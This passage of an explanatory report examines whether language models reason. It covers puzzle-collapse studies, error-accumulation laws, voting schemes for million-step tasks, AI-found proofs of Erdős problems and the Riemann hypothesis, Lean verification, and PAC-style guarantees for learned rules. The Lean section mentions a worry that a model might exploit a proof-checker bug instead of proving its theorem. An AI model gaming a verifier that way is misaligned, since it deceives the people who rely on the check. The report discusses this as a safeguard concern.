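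*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each with several levels of difficulty. All six models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth. The ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, which collapsed at the fourth level of Hanoi, was far ahead on logical formulas, where it passed every level up to the sixth. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

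These results support Kambhampati's description of uneven progress, but they don't test Bubeck's claim, because all six models are older than GPT-5.5. They also don't settle the dispute about output limits, because Utsho and colleagues recorded a collapse whenever a model failed to give a complete, readable solution within its token budget. A model that stopped writing could therefore get the same mark as one that lost track of the disks.

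### What independent errors would do

A constant rate of small mistakes can also produce a fall to zero that looks like the sudden loss of an ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of its earlier moves, it gets all L moves right with probability p^L. With p = 0.999, this is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, for ten disks and about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ for twenty.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
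|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because the solver has to complete the smaller puzzle twice. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves most puzzles with eight disks but almost none with twelve, even though its accuracy per move is the same.

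Utsho and colleagues propose that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. This test doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi. They give the formula p^L and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, but the formula applies just as well to a system that knows the algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake.

The formula doesn't fit the Apple results well, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all puzzles with five disks. If that means 95%, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and at that rate it should have solved about 66% of puzzles with eight disks. But almost all the eight-disk solutions in its chains of thought were wrong, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew.

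Randomness in how the models choose tokens does not explain the collapse. A model normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most likely token instead, it collapsed at eight disks, solving none of the puzzles. With random draws, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

### An error law with two parameters

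Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a different formula. They treat the real model as a slightly inaccurate copy of a hypothetical network that solves the task perfectly. At each step of a long calculation, the model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. In practice it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and the resulting errors add up over the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold.

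They reject the formula for independent errors because the same slightly wrong attention weights affect every step, which makes the errors related. They also report that the formula fits their data badly.

To get a formula, they assume that the largest error in a task has q separate components, each following a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The accuracy a is the probability that the combined error stays below the threshold:

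a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise per token relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table below compares the accuracy this gives for r = 0.0001 with the accuracy under independent errors, at an error rate chosen so that the two match at length 100.

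| Length of task | Two-parameter law | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Under the two-parameter law, accuracy stays close to 100% for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to how Claude's accuracy changed. If a model solves 95% of puzzles with 31 moves and q is 2, the law predicts that it will solve only about 4% of those with 255. The law doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, which may be a separate effect.

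Raju and Netrapalli tested the law with 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplication, and adding numbers in decimal and binary. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and labelled the disks randomly so that a memorised list of moves would not fit. The prompt also gave a rule for which disk to move. For example, 12 in binary is 1100, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so move 12 uses the third-smallest disk. Even with this rule, accuracy collapsed along the predicted curve as c grew. They conclude that accumulated noise causes the collapse, not a failure of reasoning.

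The law failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two numbers without instructions. Its accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it used different methods for different lengths, which would violate their assumption that a single slightly faulty procedure produces all the answers. When they made it split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the law. Other deviations were smaller. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed short lists less accurately than the law predicted.

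A good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause. The law has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and many formulas can match a curve that starts near 100% and falls to zero. Raju and Netrapalli also report that the data fit about as well if the bell curve's width grows with the square root of the length, as it would if the errors were unrelated. They prefer their version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

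They found more direct support for the theory when they tried to reduce the noise. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit is labelled with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped the model attend to the right digits, as the theory predicts, but the new prompt also changed the multiplication method, which could have helped in other ways.

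Whether accumulated noise counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how we define reasoning. It is a different failure from having no procedure, and engineers have long known how to build reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and took three measures against errors.

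1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. An ordinary program passes the new position to the next call, so the model never sees the rest of the history.
2. The program asks for the same move several times and treats each reply as a vote. It stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
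3. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. In earlier tests, such replies had often come from a model that had become confused.

To calculate the effect of voting, suppose the replies are independent, each is right with probability p, and all wrong replies give the same answer. A sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones, has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. If every vote is switched, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

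With p = 0.99, the odds that a single reply is correct are 99 to 1, and raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct result by 99.

| Required lead k | Odds of the right move | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

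Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of replies per move from about 3.1 to 4.1. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more replies per move.

GPT-4.1-mini had a lower error rate than this example, with about one in 1,000 of its shorter replies wrong. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Meyerson and colleagues used that lead, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

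However, people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step, and the program kept track of the position. This resembles column addition in which the model supplies each entry of the addition table and the program moves from column to column. Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish having the idea for a solution from carrying it out, and they tested only the second. Their result shows that a model can be accurate enough at single steps to support a very long deduction, provided that something else supplies the strategy and keeps track of the position.

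### Steps that voting cannot fix

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on every move and that repeated replies to the same prompt are independent. It also assumes that all wrong votes go to a single wrong answer, which is harmless because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat. If one move is much harder for the model than the others, the formula can be badly wrong.

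Suppose the model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. With a lead of three, the right answer wins that vote with a probability of just 23%, so the whole run can't succeed more often than that. Requiring a lead of ten lowers the chance to below 2%. This one move would barely change the model's average accuracy over a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues checked 10,000 moves for repeated errors, but a random sample of that size would miss the hard move about 99% of the time. A generalisation bound limits the average error, which can be low even when one move usually fails. A later section covers theorems that limit how errors grow in the worst case.

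The million-move run showed some signs of correlated errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted long or badly formatted replies, and it fell when they discarded those replies. A few moves were still unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

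In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé showed that such steps can stop the method from working. They measured how often models got each move wrong when shown only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, so voting worked. In Checker Jumping, most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and to GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting with 15.

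The mistakes were simple. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, so the board came out one space too short. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, a weakness connected with how well they handle inputs longer than those in training. The moves that caused errors also differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. Votes from several models might therefore work better than repeated votes from one.

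A model can sometimes get a hard move right by starting from an earlier position, because the preceding moves give it helpful context that an isolated call lacks. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right only half the time when it started from the position just before that move. When it started two moves earlier and wrote out a series of moves, it got the same move right every time.

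Pushkin and Abbé built a method called LEAD on this finding. LEAD first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it has the model write out eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before. It rejects any series that contradicts a move already made, then votes on the next move. With o4-mini, voting on single moves failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour, whereas LEAD succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 but used nearly five times as many tokens.

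LEAD still detects a hard move only when the model's replies differ. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 repeated the same wrong answer so consistently that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 replies per move to find one that differed. LEAD then succeeded in 80% of runs. If a model always makes the same mistake on some move, only a check from outside the model can expose it.

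## Solutions to open mathematical problems

An open problem is a strong test of whether a model is recalling a solution, because no complete solution exists for it to have stored. Newly written school problems can also rule out stored answers, but familiar methods often solve them. If a familiar method could solve a famous open problem, somebody would probably have tried it already. The test fails if the problem has already been solved.

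### Erdős problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. It lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened in October 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding out that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had identified ten such problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, turned this into an announcement that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

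Mathematicians quickly pointed out that the solutions were already in old papers and textbooks, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but he described the search as "surprising and useful" in The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*. One of the papers GPT-5 found was in German.

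"Listed as open" meant only that the website had no record of a solution. The lack of a record is weak evidence that an obscure problem is unsolved, but much stronger evidence when specialists have worked on the problem for decades. This is one reason the two results below are better evidence.

### Points at distance one

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

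A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. In a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and there are about 6n pairs. By choosing the scale well for each n, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall towards 1 for every arrangement, so that none could do much better than the grid.

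In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The conjecture ruled this out for every such δ. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point grows so slowly that n has to become about 3 × 10²¹ times larger for it to double.

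The proof builds on a known way to understand the grid, which treats each point as a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The 12 points at distance 5 from zero come from the different ways of combining the factors of 5, which are 2 + i and 2 − i. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries give more pairs at distance 1. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but their use in plane geometry was a surprise.

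People contributed little to finding the proof. OpenAI's staff gave a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model, which they had not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians, including Bloom, then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

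OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine describes the abridged version as a "rewritten summary" that two experts produced with another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told the magazine that the company had "released the chain of thought". Such a summary can present the main ideas, but it is poor evidence of how the model found them or how many failed approaches it tried.

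### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error at any x above 2,657 is less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 1.1 million for x = 10¹².

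On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

Alpöge contributed much more to the work described in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) than anyone did to the search for the unit distance proof. According to the announcement quoted there, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler "toy" problem, and guided the work to a setting where they might apply to the real one. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

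Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument, which settled a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions take the place of whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The plan was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over primes up to X.

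*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) describes the rest of the argument. The theta lifts, together with Galois representations and bounds of a kind known from Iwasawa theory, limit the size of certain sums over primes. The Mellin transform, a standard tool, connects these sums to the zeros, and a zero with real part above 1/2 would make them exceed this limit. The zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so there can't be any on the other side either.

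The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance result, although the problem is far more important. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic had reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis had failed but had produced a partial result.

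Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code, alongside a four-page note with a timeline, but did not publish a conventional paper. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code records the finished argument but not the failed attempts. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians are still working out a readable account. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements but doesn't prove those outright. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement.

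### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone understood it, because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

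The syllogisms from the start of this report show how the checking works. In Lean, a proof that all A are B is a function that takes anything that is an A and returns a proof that it is a B. Someone with a proof that all B are C can apply the two functions in turn, which proves that all A are C. The checker confirms that the second function accepts the kind of output that the first one returns. If the second premise is instead "all C are B", its function accepts only things that are C, but the first function shows only that the thing is a B, so the checker rejects the proof.

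A successful check therefore means that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. Even if the checker works perfectly, the author may have added an axiom, in the extreme case the theorem itself, or the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists both problems among the things someone has to check before trusting a proof in Lean.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.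 If a faulty translation covered only natural numbers below zero, the theorem would be true because there are none, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

Lean code may also correctly state a different theorem from the one in the accompanying paper. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. The code for one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

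Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Eight days later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four.

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.
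2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Roughly, the axioms are that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as equal.

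The independent checkers matter because the checking program can itself contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that, if set theory is sound, they can't accept a false proof.

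None of this says anything about how reliable Claude is. A checker gives the same verdict on a file whether its author usually succeeds or has failed a thousand times before. Unlike a generalisation bound, a proof checker settles one answer and gives no error rate for the next. (Language models trained to judge proofs are different, because they make errors whose rate has to be measured.)

### Recombined fragments, search and unreported failures

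Neither proof could have come from recalling a whole answer. The unit distance result shows this especially clearly, because it disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians believed. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have tried to prove the conjecture.

Defenders of Kambhampati's approximate-retrieval account can reply that the models combined memorised fragments. All the main tools in the unit distance proof were already known, and moving from the Gaussian integers to a larger number system is a common step in number theory. In the companion paper, Bloom expects AI to solve more problems by "pushing the existing technical machinery to its limit". Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), complained that someone had to reverse engineer examples found by Claude to discover that they used earlier work by Noam Elkies and others.

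The model did use known theorems, but mathematicians also build proofs from those. It could not have remembered the connection between class field towers and distances in the plane, because nobody had written it down. It also had to get every step between them right, or the outside mathematicians would have found a gap. Calling this retrieval would mean counting multi-step deduction as retrieval.

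Large-scale search is a better objection. If a system produces a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts and a checker rejects the rest, the system has a 99.3% chance of at least one success after 5,000 attempts. That proof looks no different from one produced by a reliable system. A proof in Lean is therefore weak evidence about how often the model's individual steps are right, since the author must repair every mistake before the checker accepts the proof.

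Blind search would still fail, because a proof that requires 200 choices among ten plausible options each has 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations. If something could confirm each choice as it was made, the search would take about 1,100 guesses on average. But Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help complete the proof, so the model has to judge well which ones are worth taking. For the unit distance proof, the model apparently also had to check its own work, since Bubeck dismissed the idea that it had relied on Lean.

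OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of problems in its collection or the number that the model failed to solve, so we can't infer the model's success rate from this one proof. A model with just a 1% chance of solving each of the 652 open Erdős problems, independently of the others, would still have a 99.9% chance of solving at least one. But a low success rate would not make the proof a fluke in the way that a correct guess on a multiple-choice question is, because guessing would not explain a long valid argument, however many failures came before it.

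### Measurements that would help decide

The most useful measurement would be a success rate on a list of problems fixed in advance, with every attempt counted. Epoch AI created the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark to make the use of Erdős problems more rigorous. Experts would still have to search the literature after each success to avoid repeating the mistake of October 2025. Rates from different years would also be hard to compare, because models solve the easier problems first, so the remaining ones are harder.

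A success rate is more informative if developers also report how much computation each attempt used. If success depends mostly on search, single attempts should rarely succeed and the rate should rise with the number of attempts, whereas a model that can usually find a proof should need only a few. OpenAI measured how its models' success on the unit distance problem varied with computation, but only after one of them had solved it. Choosing a problem for that reason will tend to make the models look better than they are on others. Reporting that a solution came from "a single prompt" doesn't show how much searching the model did, since one prompt can start a very long search.

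To test whether a solution recombines fragments of the training data, researchers could train a model on text that includes class field towers and plane geometry but leaves out earlier uses of number theory in geometry, then see whether it still finds the connection. This would be extremely expensive for a large model. Estimates of influence like those of Ruis and colleagues would cost less but be much less certain.

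Testing models on altered problems would take even less work. Mathematicians have shown that the unit distance conjecture does hold, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. A model that had applied a remembered pattern might try to reuse its construction for those distances, while one that had followed the argument should be able to identify the step that fails. That theorem is already published, so researchers would need new variations that the model could not have read about.

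## Guaranteed conclusions from premises learned from data

Mathematical proofs start from axioms, but elsewhere people mostly learn their premises from experience, and these premises have exceptions. Well before large language models existed, a few computer scientists asked how much we can trust a valid deduction from such premises.

The usual approach was to learn a complete set of rules and then reason with it. In *Learning to Reason* (1997), Khardon and Roth answered each question directly from the examples, without first learning the rules. According to Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, this produced an efficient system even though both steps of the usual approach were very hard. Nobody knew how to learn the rules efficiently, and answering questions from a finished set of rules was NP-hard, which means that probably no fast method works in every case.

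Answering a question from examples requires deduction only when the examples are incomplete. If they are complete, one can check whether nearly every bird in an aviary either flies or eats fish by counting the birds that do in a random sample. In Juba's illustration of the incomplete case, a visitor knows that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, most of the birds ignore the fish. A bird that doesn't eat fish isn't a penguin, so it can fly. If 95% of the birds don't eat fish, at least 95% can fly, although the visitor hasn't seen any of them fly.

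### Rules that a system can learn and combine

Leslie Valiant, who founded PAC learning in 1984, kept explicit rules but required them to be learnable. *Robust logics* (2000) starts from the problem that large systems of hand-written logic tend to break because programmers can't use every relation's name consistently. Valiant's system would instead learn from examples what counts as, say, an arch of wooden blocks, using ready-made recognisers for relations such as "on top of". Rules learned from the same world should then roughly agree with it and with one another.

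*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) illustrates how such rules combine. In one scene, Bob has insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe. The system has learned from many other scenes that people take revenge on anyone who insults someone they like, so it adds the fact that Sue takes revenge on Bob. Other rules can then use this new fact, a process Valiant calls chaining.

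One reason for chaining is that some situations are too rare to provide any data. The survey *AI Reasoning Systems* (2018) takes this argument from Valiant's earlier work. Valiant's example is whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People can answer this without having seen examples of Greek philosophers' appliances, presumably by combining rules they learned separately.

Valiant writes that if each rule is 90% accurate, a conclusion reached by chaining rules has a lower bound on its accuracy, such as 80%, provided that the distribution of scenes stays reasonably stable. For two rules, the 80% comes from adding their 10% failure rates and subtracting the total from 100%.

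### Adding up the failure rates of the premises

A statement is (1−ε)-valid if it is true in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the situations that a fixed random source produces. Suppose a conclusion follows logically from k premises, which fail in at most fractions ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ of situations, respectively.

1. Take a situation in which the conclusion is false. The premises can't all be true there, because true premises would make the conclusion true. At least one premise is therefore false.
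2. So the conclusion can fail only in situations where some premise fails.
3. The chance that at least one premise fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The conclusion therefore fails in at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ of situations.

Here is an example with five premises, each true on 99% of days.

- On weekdays, the 7:40 train runs.
- If the train runs, it reaches the city by 8:30.
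- If it reaches the city by 8:30, Ana catches the 8:35 bus.
- If Ana catches the bus, she is in the office by 8:50.
- If Ana is in the office by 8:50, the meeting starts at nine.

It follows that the meeting starts at nine on weekdays. Out of 1,000 days, each premise fails on at most 10, so the conclusion fails on at most 50 and is 95% valid.

The argument doesn't assume that the failures are independent, unlike the simplest calculation for the Tower of Hanoi. If snow causes all five failures on the same 10 days, the conclusion holds on 99% of days. But the failures could instead fall on 50 different days. Juba proves that, without more knowledge of the source, nobody can guarantee that all the premises hold together more often than the sum of their failure rates allows.

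| Premises | Each 99% valid | Each 99.9% valid | Each 99.99% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 20 | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 90% |

With 100 premises, each 99% likely to be true, the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the conclusion is true falls to zero. The conclusion may still be true most of the time, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

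The number of deductive steps doesn't appear in the sum, because a sound step never leads from true statements to a false one. A derivation from five premises has the same guarantee whether it takes four steps or a million. Column addition has at most 200 premises, the entries of the table, however many digits the numbers have. A premise used repeatedly counts only once, as long as it covers every use within a situation. For example, "All the squirrels in this forest are grey" covers every squirrel in the forest. If the premise is only that each squirrel has a 99% chance of being grey, a conclusion about 100 squirrels depends on 100 uncertain claims.

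The guarantee is weakest in rare situations, the ones Valiant wanted chaining for. If questions like the one about Aristotle make up 0.1% of the source, a 99%-valid premise could be false in all of them. Conditional premises have a related weakness, because they count as true whenever their condition doesn't hold. "If the train doesn't run, Ana takes a taxi" is 99% valid when the train fails to run on 1% of days, even if Ana has never taken a taxi.

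Testing the premises together can avoid much of the loss in the table. Suppose someone wants a 95%-valid conclusion from 100 premises fixed in advance, with 99% confidence. If they test each premise separately, each has to be 99.95% valid, and the basic sample bound requires about 18,400 examples without a counterexample. Testing "all 100 premises are true" as a single statement requires about 93. This works only if every example shows whether each premise holds, and examples in real data often don't show this.

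### Learning only what a question needs

Juba's 2012 method handles incomplete examples without writing down any learned rules. For each bird in the aviary, it tries to prove from the observed facts and the background knowledge that the bird can fly. The proof succeeds for a bird that ignores the fish and fails for one that eats it. The method accepts the conclusion if few enough proofs fail. For example, about 3,750 birds are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a conclusion that is less than 93% valid from one that follows from facts observable in at least 97% of cases. This number doesn't depend on how many rules the system might have learned.

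The drawback is that people can't inspect the learned knowledge, because the method produces only a separate proof for each example. In *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, Juba (2019) therefore looks for explicit premises, but only those that might help answer the question. To prove that a sculpture is broken, for instance, Juba's method may find a background rule that fragile objects break when something crushes them. It then needs two premises, that the sculpture is fragile and that something crushed it. It checks each one against the examples and adopts it if there is no counterexample.

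The theorem guarantees that the learned premises are jointly (1−ε)-valid, so we don't have to add their failure rates. Longer proofs instead require more data, because there are more of them to choose from. For instance, proofs of up to 1,000 bits need about as many complete examples as the class of 2^1000 rules did earlier.

A method that learns explicit premises can also miss conclusions that the 2012 method finds. Suppose a club admits anyone who has a ticket or is on the guest list, and half of the visitors have only a ticket while the other half are only on the list. Every visitor may enter, but "has a ticket" and "is on the list" are each false half the time, so a method that can learn only simple facts finds no premise to use. The 2012 method succeeds because it can use a different proof for each visitor.

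### Counterexamples that nobody sees

*Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) extends the search for explicit premises to rules about all the objects in a situation, such as "all squirrels are grey". Writing out such rules object by object soon becomes impractical, since a rule that relates two objects has a million instances among 1,000 objects, so the method works with the general rule instead. It counts a rule as true in a situation only if the rule has no exceptions there. "All squirrels are grey" is therefore 90% valid if at least 90% of forests contain no squirrel of another colour.

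Exceptions are then easy to miss. Suppose brown squirrels live only in valleys without cameras. Photographs from forests with brown squirrels look just like those from forests without them, so no number of photographs can put an upper limit on how often the rule is false. Ge and Juba prove this in general. If violations of a rule never appear in the data, a source in which the rule always holds and one in which it often fails can produce identical data. Belle and Juba's earlier *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) avoided this problem by checking rules only on the objects named in the question and background knowledge, plus a limited number of others, so it didn't certify a rule for squirrels outside that group.

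Ge and Juba instead require what they call bounded concealment. Whenever a rule is false in a situation, the data must show a counterexample with probability at least η. A rule that fails in more than a share ε of situations then produces a visible counterexample in at least a share ηε of the examples. For one rule fixed in advance, the basic sample bound becomes

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (ηε)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires 300 examples if every violation is visible and about 3,000 if only one in ten is. Someone who stops at 300 and wrongly assumes that every violation is visible will believe that the rule fails less than 1% of the time, but the data only support a limit of 10%. A better method couldn't reduce the number of examples much, because Ge and Juba also prove a lower bound, which is about 1,150 for these values.

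We can't determine η from the data, because hidden counterexamples don't appear in them. We have to work it out from how people collected the data. If researchers fully record a random tenth of the squirrels, they have at least a one in ten chance of seeing a brown squirrel in any forest that has one. Such a guarantee is harder to get from surveys. Juba's 2019 paper notes that people with unusually high or low incomes may be more likely to leave the question about income blank, so the people who would disprove a rule about incomes may be the ones missing from the data.

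Complicated rules are also harder to check. If a coin toss decides whether each fact is visible, a counterexample involving k facts is fully visible with probability 1/2ᵏ. For ten facts, η is about 0.001, and the number of examples needed rises from 300 to about 307,000.

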